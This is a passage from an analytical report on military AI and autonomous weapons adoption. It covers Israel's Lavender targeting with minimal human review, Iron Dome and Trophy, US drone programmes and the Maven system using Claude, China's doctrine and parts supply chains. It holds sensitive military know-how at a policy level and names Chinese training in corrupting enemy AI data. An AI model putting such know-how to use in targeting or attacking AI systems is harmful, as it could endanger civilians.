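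Other news reports add less confirmation than their number suggests, because outlets took the unnamed officers' accounts from the *Guardian*, with which +972 had shared them (Fortune, 2024). Fortune said it could not verify the officers' claims. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including one that used phone data to monitor the evacuation of civilians, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the officers' complaints about phones but doesn't show how often the errors led to a strike.

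### Old software, new rules

The table sets out what changed within the IDF, and who says so.

| | Before October 2023 | Early in the war | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring people by software | In use by May 2021 | Used on tens of thousands | Officer's lecture and anonymous officers |
| Home attacks on junior militants | Not regular practice | Permitted for every rank | Anonymous officers; the IDF says its legal policy did not change |
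| Check on a junior target | Full investigation, if attacked at all | About 20 seconds | Anonymous officers; the IDF denies it |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior target | None | 15 to 20, at times 5 | Anonymous officers; the IDF denies fixed limits |
| Warning shots at roofs | Common | Stopped "where there is an enemy" | Air force chief of staff |
| Targets struck per day | 103–188 | 429 | IDF figures |

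If the officers' accounts are broadly right, the war mostly loosened the rules for using the targeting software. The software itself had changed less since 2021. The army may have improved it and added tracking tools, but it took only about two weeks to go from using Lavender as an aid to letting officers adopt its list without checking the reasons. That was hardly enough time to build and test such a system.

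The officers say the army first widened its definition of a target, then turned to automation because people could not process all the names. One could argue instead that the software caused the rules to change, since commanders might never have declared tens of thousands of junior militants to be targets if they had no means of finding them. But the IDF had much of the software during the 2021 war and did not adopt the looser rules then, which supports the officers' account.

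But no war in Gaza combined the rules of 2023 with the methods of 2008, so nobody can tell how far the bombing would have slowed once the army had struck the targets it already knew about. The army might have assigned more analysts, bombed more towers or accepted a lower rate. Ben Daniel says that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. The army did bomb at a very high rate in the first five days, before officers could simply adopt Lavender's lists, but that does not show it could have kept up that rate.

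The pressure that reduced human control in Gaza also differed from the pressure in Ukraine. The Israeli government and army wanted so many targets that there was too little time to examine the names. An officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets. Hamas did not jam the link between an officer and a database, and Israel had enough aircraft and pilots. A military much stronger than its enemy can therefore also have a reason to automate, even when it faces no threat of defeat and its communications work.

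### Iron Dome and Trophy

War did bring Israel new defensive systems. In the 2006 war in Lebanon, Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into northern Israel and killed more than 40 civilians. Militants in Gaza had been firing rockets at southern Israel since 2001. The defence ministry's research branch was already looking for a way to intercept short-range rockets, but many officers thought it would cost too much. In February 2007, six months after the Lebanon war, the defence minister chose Iron Dome.

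Iron Dome's radar tracks a rocket, and its software calculates where the rocket will land. The software plans an interception if the rocket threatens a town, but not if it is heading for open ground. The crew has only seconds to act, and published descriptions differ on whether someone must approve each launch or can only stop it. The IDF deployed the first battery in March 2011 and shot down its first rocket that April, more than four years after choosing the system.

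Rafael had already developed Trophy, a system that protects tanks, when the Lebanon war began. Small radars on the tank detect an approaching missile, and a launcher fires a burst of metal pellets to destroy it. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, so the crew would not have time to approve Trophy's shot. Once the crew switches Trophy on, it fires by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon in much the same sense as the Phalanx gun on a ship.

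The army did not pay to fit Trophy to its tanks until after Hezbollah's anti-tank missiles damaged dozens of them in 2006. The IDF declared the system operational in 2009, and it first stopped a missile in combat in March 2011, near Gaza. As with Lavender, the technology existed before the war that led to its wide use. Adopting Trophy took longer because the army spent years fitting radars and launchers to tanks, whereas it could approve Lavender's lists with an order.

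Israel could use both defensive systems without accepting more risk to civilians. A false alarm wastes an interceptor or endangers soldiers near a tank, whereas a false match in Lavender could kill a family. Israel therefore had less reason to require a person's approval before the defensive systems fired, and the speed of incoming weapons gave it a strong reason not to. Its enemies' rockets and missiles created the demand for both systems when no great-power war was in prospect. The United States became important later, when Israel needed more Iron Dome batteries. In 2010, when the design had been chosen and the first batteries were nearly ready, President Obama asked Congress for $205 million to help Israel buy more.

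## What peacetime programmes in the United States and China have delivered

If great-power rivalry drives the adoption of autonomous weapons, its effects should be clearest in the United States and China, which can afford almost any weapon and think they may have to fight each other. American officials set public targets and deadlines, so outsiders can compare what they promised with what troops received. China publishes far less. The United States bombed Iran in 2026, so it is not a pure example of peacetime, but it began its best-known drone programmes with a much larger war in mind.

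### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), the Pentagon wanted to counter China's military build-up by getting American companies to mass-produce drones and the armed services to adopt them. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, warned of "immense technological and personnel challenges".

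By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, as The Washington Times (2025) reports, and some members of Congress complained that they also had trouble getting information. Hicks had promised "multiple thousands". Even if that meant only 2,000 and "hundreds" meant 999, troops received less than half of what she promised.

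Officials still described the programme as a success. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth testified in June 2025 that it had "made enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft. Aviation Today (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had run its first phase, pointed to the hundreds of drones delivered and thousands more on contract, and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished". His view has some merit, since two years is quick for an American weapons programme.

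But Replicator mostly bought a weapon that already existed. Steckler (2026) finds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that most of the delivered drones were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. A Switchblade's operator watches its video and chooses the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Replicator therefore increased the number of American drones but did little to make them more autonomous.

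Jake Steckler, a former army aviation officer, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator. Both blamed bureaucracy. Hicks had hoped to avoid creating a new bureaucracy by giving the programme no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the weapons. Two offices then shared the Switchblade, one managing the aircraft and the other the munition. These problems support the view that organisation determines how fast weapons are adopted, because China's build-up had given the Pentagon a strong motive and the Switchblade was already on sale.

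### A budget 240 times larger

Replicator then passed to a new body within Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

The increase looks larger than it is. An official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together all the Pentagon's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, for the first time, so it must include work that other budgets had paid for. The request also covers much besides autonomous weapons. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the main $53.6 billion.

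| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against them | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| "Collaborative autonomy" | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Some of the unmanned systems in the first row will have autonomous functions, but the only row specifically for autonomy is among the smallest. China was only part of the motive. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a senior Pentagon planner, justified drone spending by pointing to what the military had seen in Ukraine (DefenseScoop, 2026).

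Congress has not been willing to provide most of the money. All but $1 billion of the request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass the Senate without being filibustered. Novelly's *'A terrible risk'* (2026) reported in June that senators who write the defence budget doubted such a bill would pass. In November Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion version was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) adds that Rogers thought a smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Such operations can therefore reduce the money available to prepare for a large war.

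The House Appropriations Committee offered DAWG $1 billion. The Senate's bill has an additional $3 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary budget request, DAWG would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted, but nearly 18 times what it had in 2026. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among America's adversaries, but argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not produce the improvements the military needs.

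### Cheap drones in bulk

The Drone Dominance programme buys small attack drones from companies that do well in contests called Gauntlets. By June 2026 the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the armed services (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). Two months later, Roblin reported that the eleven winners of the first contest were short of parts (2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). In September the Pentagon still planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second contest (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). In October Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of attack drones that year and millions later.

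Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, by Steckler's figures, so 60,000 would last it less than a week. Meeting Hegseth's targets would not necessarily mean more autonomy either. A Ukrainian drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable won the first contest by more than ten points out of 100.

Rivalry with China probably slows this programme as well as motivating it, because Chinese companies make most of the world's cheap drone parts and American rules limit the use of those parts in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". That sounds like an exaggeration for a whole drone, but a company that can't use the cheapest motors and batteries will pay more and may wait longer. Ukraine still buys Chinese parts, though it has been trying for years to replace them.

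### Uncrewed fighters and a new command

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry missiles. They suit the distances of the Pacific much better than FPV drones do. In 2023 the air force planned around a figure of 1,000 aircraft. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first models. General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The air force hopes to have such aircraft in service by the end of the decade.

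About a year and a half from selection to first flight is fast for a combat jet. Steckler thinks the autonomy these aircraft need is within reach, because a jet can carry large sensors and powerful computers that would not fit on a small drone. These jets are the best American evidence that rivalry can produce something the war in Ukraine has not. But flying in formation and avoiding other aircraft don't make a jet an autonomous weapon, and the air force says people will decide when to use lethal force. Prototypes have come much sooner than routine use, as adoption-capacity theory would predict for something so expensive and disruptive.

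Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November scheduled the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The memo also required officials to send the armed services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December and to give the president a candidate for commander by 7 January. Such careers could provide the path to promotion that Rosen thinks a new way of fighting needs.

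Congress must pass a law to create a new command of this kind. Without one, according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, but the resulting headquarters might have much less authority than Hegseth wants. If the command opens on time, it will be more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator. Ukraine, by comparison, created its drone branch two years after the full-scale invasion.

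| Programme | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Multiple thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds, mostly Switchblades |
| Drone Dominance | About 60,000 drones from the second contest alone | A first batch and nearly 2,000 more by June 2026 |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | In service by the end of the decade | Two prototype designs flying since 2025 |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Operating by October 2027 | A plan and an approved mission |

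### Eight barriers

Steckler groups the reasons for slow adoption into eight barriers and considers how each would change in a total war with an equally powerful country such as China. The table gives one example from the study for each barrier.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Detection software performs about 30% worse on a small onboard computer than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
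| Cultural inertia | The army treated drones as assistants to helicopter pilots | Falls after some early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Falls quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress kept the air force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | The United States needs Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but key parts stay scarce |
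| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013, but the navy could not use it until 2019 | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration complexities | Replicator gave units no new doctrine for using their drones | Stays difficult |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots have waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to attack | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

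War and rivalry affect different barriers on this list. A distant threat from China can lead Congress to pass procurement reforms, as it did for 2026, and to fund research. It has much less effect on a battalion commander who sees no use for a new drone. The last three barriers arise after someone has built the weapon, which helps explain why a large research budget may bring few new weapons into use.

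A government can also remove a barrier to adoption in peacetime. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and the office's budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors warned that troops could get new tools that fail when they need them most. Steckler wants more testing, arguing that soldiers will not use weapons they do not trust. If that is right, cutting tests could mean that weapons are first fielded sooner but take longer to come into routine use.

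### Two decades of helicopters and drones

The longest case in the study begins in Iraq in 2006, when an American task force called ODIN flew drones together with Apache attack helicopters. Its missions had succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft operated alone. Pairing them raised the rate to as much as 95 per cent, according to A.T. Ball, the retired colonel who commanded the aviation brigade. The task force kept changing its equipment and tactics as it learned what worked.

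The army did little with this lesson. In 2014 it began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, a drone it already had, mainly to make up for scout helicopters it was retiring. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Apache crews were already busy and did not want another machine to manage. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing, which continued until 2025.

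Combat had clearly shown first that a pairing could work and then that this one did not, but neither finding changed the programme for years. Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. The study draws partly on personal experience, since Steckler's own squadron won an army award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. An insider may exaggerate the faults of one branch, but the dates alone are hard to explain without such a culture.

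The United States was at war in Iraq or Afghanistan for most of those two decades, but neither war threatened its survival. Its experience is further evidence that war alone does not bring quick adoption.

### What a total war would change

Steckler's forecast relies mainly on Ukraine and the Second World War. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The United States set up a board with sweeping power over industry within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but it had already spent two years preparing and supplying allies. In its haste, it also put the B-29 bomber into production before engineers had finished testing it, and the air force lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

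Danger can also make a commander more cautious. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. This was sensible, since the ship already worked and the captain had no time to learn a new system. A Ukrainian soldier was less cautious about cheap drones, telling Steckler that if one goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". War's effect on a commander's willingness to try something new may depend on how serious a failure would be.

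Steckler expects the United States to buy large numbers of cheap, human-piloted drones before it relies on fully autonomous ones, even in a total war. That matches most of Ukraine's experience. The study came out in August 2026, before self-guided Russian jet drones struck Kyiv that December, so its claim that all unmanned systems still need a human pilot now looks too strong. Its industrial argument holds up better. The United States could not build a battery factory in a week, even in an emergency, and a war with China would cut off the largest supplier.

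### Maven before the Iran war

Maven allows a rare before-and-after comparison because the Pentagon had worked on it for almost nine years before using it in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how this decision-support system works. It marks possible targets in satellite or drone video. When the user selects one, Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and weapons that could attack it. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

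Steckler reports figures from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles images and maps, who is quoted in Katrina Manson's book about the project. By the official's account, the military once processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Software that recognises objects in images raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. However, "processing" a target may mean much less than checking that it is lawful and correct.

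Exercises give better evidence that the system improved before the war. In 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best-known American targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir, which builds Maven, says the number of users had been doubling every six months for over two years. In November 2024, fifteen months before the first strikes on Iran, the company announced that it would bring Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks.

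### War or newer models?

The air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to White House figures cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

| | Targets per day |
|---|---|
| Processing before image recognition | Fewer than 100 |
| Processing with image recognition | 1,000 |
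| Processing with Claude added | 5,000 |
| American strikes in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
| American strikes after three weeks | 300–500 |
| American strikes, average over 38 days | 342 |

On average, American forces struck about 7 per cent as many targets as Maven could reportedly process, so something other than the software was limiting the campaign, at least after the first days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* cites aircraft maintenance, crew rest and a shrinking target list. People had to identify each new target, check it and plan an attack. The American average was also below the 478 targets a day that Airwars calculates for Israel's first 23 days in Gaza in 2023. However, Israel was also bombing Iran during the American campaign, and in the first two weeks it struck more targets there than American forces did.

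The reported rise from under 100 to 5,000 therefore came more from newer models than from this war. Both kinds of software were available before the bombing started, and private companies had developed Claude largely for civilian customers. The war lasted 38 days, which was too short to develop a new model. But earlier wars did contribute. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for suspected terrorists, because analysts could not watch all the footage from the Middle East.

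The war with Iran greatly increased the military's use of Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and unclassified use by 38 per cent. Peak daily use measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 45 times its earlier level. At one point it reached some 20 billion tokens a day. People seem to have given the language models far more work or let them run longer tasks, but token counts don't measure whether decisions improved.

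Nine days into the war, the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. His memo justified the decision by the need to connect the whole military's sensors and commanders, a project that dates from 2019 and that the Pentagon would want for a war with China. The timing suggests that the war helped, perhaps by hastening a decision that was coming anyway.

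Nobody outside the government can check how much Maven contributed to particular strikes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its wartime performance with Al-Monitor (2026). On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Processing outdated intelligence faster does not correct it, and may leave less time for someone to notice the mistake.

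Commercial AI gave the American military a capability that neither war nor rivalry had produced directly, but the military did not fully control it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A Pentagon official admitted that the department had depended on a single supplier and could not easily start using others in classified systems.

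### China's "intelligentized" warfare

China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. Border clashes with Vietnam continued through the 1980s, and Chinese soldiers fought Indian troops in the Himalayas in 2020, but nobody below the most senior ranks has experience of a large campaign. So if war were necessary for adopting autonomous weapons, we would expect China to have very few.

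China's military doctrine expects many autonomous weapons. Chinese strategists describe modern armies as passing through three stages. They are first mechanised, then "informatized", with networks connecting the force, and finally "intelligentized", with AI helping to run it. China wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Some Chinese military writers expect fighting to become too fast for people to follow, so machines would have to make many of the decisions.

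China's lack of combat experience may make AI more attractive. Its leaders have complained of a "peace disease" in the armed forces and doubted whether officers can command a modern battle. Simulations can give those officers practice, and software could take over some of the decisions they find hard. But the Communist Party insists on close control of the military, which is a reason not to let weapons act alone. It is unclear from the doctrine whether concern about inexperience or about political control would matter more in a war over Taiwan.

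A doctrine for using a weapon also does not mean that the weapon is in service. The table separates the systems China has shown in public from evidence that its forces use them.

| System | Shown or tested | Evidence of service | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting loitering munitions | Chinese ASN-301 in a 2017 parade | China bought Israeli Harpys in the 1990s | Software |
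| GJ-11 stealth combat drone | First flight of the prototype in 2013, parade in 2019 | Satellite images of several at an air base in Tibet in 2025 | Unknown |
| Uncrewed jets to accompany fighters | Several types in a September 2025 parade | None clear by the end of 2025 | Unknown |
| Drone swarms | 119 drones in 2017, a truck-launched group in 2020 | Tests and exercises | Unknown |
| Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to release smaller ones | Air show in 2024, first flight in December 2025 | None at that time | Unknown |

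A parade proves only that someone has built a full-size object. The swarm tests are slightly better evidence because the drones flew, but a state-owned electronics company ran both tests under conditions it chose. Flying 119 drones in formation also doesn't require any of them to find a target.

Procurement notices show what the Chinese military wants to buy. Its units and research institutes have advertised for autonomous vehicles, swarm technology and target-recognition software. But a notice can lead to just a single research prototype, and secret purchases never appear. Corruption makes deliveries even harder to judge. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had run the military's equipment-buying department, for bribery. Some expensive purchases are easier to confirm. In December 2024 China launched the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with an electromagnetic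 catapult that could launch large drones, and the navy is unlikely to have paid for such a ship only for show.

Most of the drones that Chinese forces are known to fly regularly still have remote operators, including the armed and reconnaissance aircraft that Japan tracks near its southern islands. The GJ-11 is the most important possible exception. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released video of one flying with crewed fighters, which suggests that the air force is at least working out how to use it. The GJ-11's level of autonomy remains secret.

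### The hardest case for war

The American X-47B, a similar flying-wing drone, first flew in 2011 and landed on an aircraft carrier two years later, but the US Navy then turned to an uncrewed tanker. China's prototype flew in 2013, and China continued the programme. Neither country was fighting an enemy that required such an aircraft, and the United States had a technical lead. The two militaries probably chose differently because of what they already had and what they were willing to give up, since the US Navy had many crewed jets and pilots who wanted to fly them.

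China therefore shows that a country can develop uncrewed combat aircraft and get them to an air base without fighting a war of its own. It is much weaker evidence that rivalry leads to weapons that choose their own targets, because the clearest Chinese example of such a weapon is the radar-hunting munition, which Israel first developed for its wars with its neighbours.

It is also hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from rivalry with the United States, because China has the industry to build drones as well as the motive. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial market, and that China is on track to control the market for the older, simpler chips that drones use in large numbers. China might have built many military drones even without an American rival. Steckler also reports that Chinese soldiers train for "counter-AI warfare",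 which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. That training makes little sense without an opponent who uses AI, so rivalry has at least shaped what the soldiers prepare for.

As far as outsiders can tell, China has not been especially quick either. The GJ-11 took about twelve years to get from its first flight to the base in Tibet, whereas Russia added guidance software to the Lancet after little more than a year of war. A stealth aircraft is far more complicated than guidance software, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that rivalry alone leads to faster adoption. The war in Ukraine exposed the Switchblade's weakness against jamming, but the GJ-11 has not been tested in war, and China has little reason to publish poor trial results.

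## How regional wars and great powers depend on each other

A great power at peace can learn from other countries' wars, as the Pentagon learned from the Switchblade's trouble with jamming. The war in Ukraine also depends on great powers, because both armies build drones with American-designed processors, Chinese parts and foreign money. It is therefore hard to say how quickly either the war or the rivalry would have produced autonomous weapons on its own.

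### Chips and parts

The Jetson, made by the American company Nvidia, is a common onboard computer for drones. Steckler reports that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have used Jetsons, and that Russia gets them on the grey market. Nvidia sells them mainly for robots and other civilian machines, so drone makers in the war put an existing chip to a new use.

Many of the cheaper parts come from China. Ukraine's foreign intelligence chief, Oleh Ivashchenko, said that 80 per cent of the critical electronics found in Russian drones in early 2025 were Chinese, according to Daily Sabah. A senior NATO official gave the same figure that October, Litnarovych reported for United24 Media. Estonian intelligence has also cited 80 per cent, but UNN reports that this was the share of critical Western components that reach Russia through China.

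Other counts differ. Ukrainian military intelligence found that 60 to 65 per cent of the electronics in a Geran-2 recovered in May 2025 were Chinese, and that American parts ranked second (Romanenko, 2025, *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*). Two months later it described a smaller decoy drone made entirely of Chinese parts (TWZ, *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components*). The share evidently varies by drone, and all these figures come from governments or officials with an interest in pressuring Beijing.

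CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces how the parts changed as Ukraine's jamming improved. A navigation antenna with four receiving elements can resist three jammers, and one with eight can resist seven. The first Gerans had four elements. By January 2025 Russia was using a Chinese antenna with eight, by March a Chinese one with 16, and by June another Chinese design. Chinese suppliers were thus improving their products against real jamming in a war that China was not fighting. How much they told the Chinese military is unknown.

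Most of these parts, including the Chinese mesh radios that Russia added in the summer of 2025, made the Geran harder to jam or easier to steer, not more autonomous. But at least one camera that Russia tried had built-in computer vision.

Ukraine needs Chinese suppliers too. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute, finds that Ukraine's drone production still relies heavily on Chinese components and materials. When China restricted exports, Ukrainian manufacturers turned to European intermediaries, according to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*. RUSI (2025) doubts that the restrictions threaten Ukraine's production in the near term. But it thinks a coalition led by Britain and Latvia would struggle to deliver the million drones it has promised Ukraine if it couldn't use any Chinese parts. China therefore has some influence over how many drones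 each army can fly.

### Money and companies

In late 2022, about two months after the Shahed drone first appeared in Ukraine, Russian officials went to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to build it in Russia. Ukraine relies much more on gifts and joint projects than Russia does. For example, Britain is helping to fund an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry, according to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026).

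American companies have also used the war to improve their weapons. Many expensive American drones did badly in Ukraine at first, but Steckler finds that some firms succeeded by testing at the front and designing for mass production. Companies owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, make interceptors, fixed-wing attack drones and FPV drones. These have flown thousands of missions and use AI in much the same ways as Ukrainian drones.

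An investor may back such a company because it can show in Ukraine that its weapon works, and because the Pentagon may later become a much larger customer. By Steckler's figures, venture capitalists invested nearly $50 billion in defence technology in 2025, up from about $7 billion a year a decade earlier. Some of that money helps Ukraine fight, but investors might have offered much less if they had expected no American orders.

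More foreign support doesn't always speed up adoption. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* (2026) argues that rigid Russian institutions limit what Russia can do with help from China, Iran and North Korea. Yet Geran engineers change antennas every few months, so people at a few drone factories may be learning quickly while the rest of the armed forces are not.

### How long a lesson takes to travel

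The United States was slow to copy the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, but soon used its copy in combat. The Houthis in Yemen had used the Iranian design against Saudi Arabia in 2019, three years before Russia used it in Ukraine. Early American work on captured Shaheds was mainly meant to improve defences and produced a target drone, the FLM-136, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*. LUCAS, an American version meant as a weapon, appeared at a Pentagon event in July 2025 (DroneXL, 2026).

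SpektreWorks, which makes the LUCAS drone, may have as few as 15 employees and won a contract worth only $30 million. According to The Jerusalem Post, the American command in the Middle East activated a LUCAS unit on 3 December 2025, four months after Hegseth had ordered faster purchases of cheap drones. A ship test-fired a LUCAS later that month. Defense News (2026) reported that the Americans first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran, whose drone they had copied to make it.

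The table compares this with two Chinese cases. Each delay starts at the first documented sign of the weapon or attack in the war in Ukraine.

| Lesson from the war | First seen | Response elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type attack drones | September 2022 | United States unveils LUCAS, July 2025 | 34 months |
| Shahed-type attack drones | September 2022 | United States uses LUCAS in combat, February 2026 | 41 months |
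| Drones launched from inside enemy territory | June 2025 | Chinese brigade practises defence, October 2025 | 4½ months |
| Explosive naval drones | September 2022 | Chinese navy practises defence, August 2025 | 35 months |
| Explosive naval drones | September 2022 | Chinese frigates practise with live fire, April 2026 | 43 months |

Only seven of the 41 months passed between the unveiling of LUCAS and its use in combat. The engineering took some time before that, but an American official told TWZ, in *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*, that the military simply got hold of a Shahed and reverse-engineered it. Most of the delay probably came before the Pentagon decided it wanted such a weapon. Once it did, a tiny company could supply one within a year.

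LUCAS is better evidence for the spread of cheap long-range drones than for the spread of autonomy. Defense News calls it autonomous, but the original Shahed flies to coordinates a person enters. American commanders have released few details of how they used LUCAS, so it is unclear whether its software has ever chosen a target.

The Chinese dates come from *Learning Without Bleeding*, a CSIS study (Lee and Bondar, 2026). Lee and Bondar compared when a new weapon or tactic appeared in Ukraine with when Chinese analysts first wrote about it and when China's armed forces visibly responded. They drew on more than 90 Chinese texts from 45 publications, according to the *South China Morning Post*. Analysts usually described a new tactic within four months, but it took a year or more to affect training, equipment or organisation.

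These delays are approximate because the study depends on what China publishes. Secret analysis may have come earlier, and a televised drill may not have been the first. Chinese state television did not mention Ukraine when it showed the brigade defending itself against drones, so the link to Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers is an inference. The inference is reasonable because Chinese analysts often study the war from the position of the side under attack. Lee and Bondar find that lessons about defence reached Chinese equipment fastest.

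A military's command system can also slow its learning from other countries' wars. In November 2026, writers in the Chinese military's newspaper complained that drone warfare moved too fast for their chain of command and cited Ukraine's Delta system as a model, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let front-line officers make more decisions. If they are right, China could copy Delta's software but still not give officers the freedom that makes it useful.

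### Weapons and data for allies

Allies can adopt a weapon faster when they buy from the company that supplies the country at war, because they don't have to wait for someone to copy it from wreckage. NATO watched Merops, an AI-powered system that launches small drones to intercept other drones, at a live-fire demonstration in Nowa Dęba, Poland, on 18 November 2025. By May 2026, American soldiers had taken Hornet attack drones to several NATO exercises in eastern Europe, before Ukraine used them heavily that summer. Demonstrations and exercises don't show that ordinary units have these weapons.

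Litnarovych reported in May 2026 that Ukraine was also willing to share its database of drone footage with Britain and other allies to help them train AI. Ukraine collected about 228 years of video in 2024 alone, or roughly 2 million hours, about four times the 500,000 hours of driving that Steckler gives for the latest dataset from Waymo, the robot-taxi company. But raw video is much less useful than video with the targets marked, and by May 2026 the footage from 2024 was at least 16 months old.

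Russia, China, Iran and North Korea also exchange lessons. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) calls them a new "learning and adaptation bloc", though not a formal alliance. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan described them to CEPA in very similar terms, so the two judgements may not be independent. The Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a division of labour in which Russia experiments with cheap drones and China turns the results into plans for autonomous swarms.

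Investigators have much better evidence of what Russia has received than of what it has given back. They can recover an Iranian airframe or a Chinese radio from a field in Ukraine, but a briefing in Beijing would leave no physical evidence for them to find. China showed its own version of the Shahed, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024, but it could have learned the design from Russia, Iran or photographs.

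### Buzzard's question

*Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026), a CSIS paper published in November, asks whether Western forces are learning from Ukraine faster than Russia, China, Iran and North Korea are. Curtis Buzzard, who led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine and made more than 30 trips there in two years, warns that a military can watch a war without learning from it.

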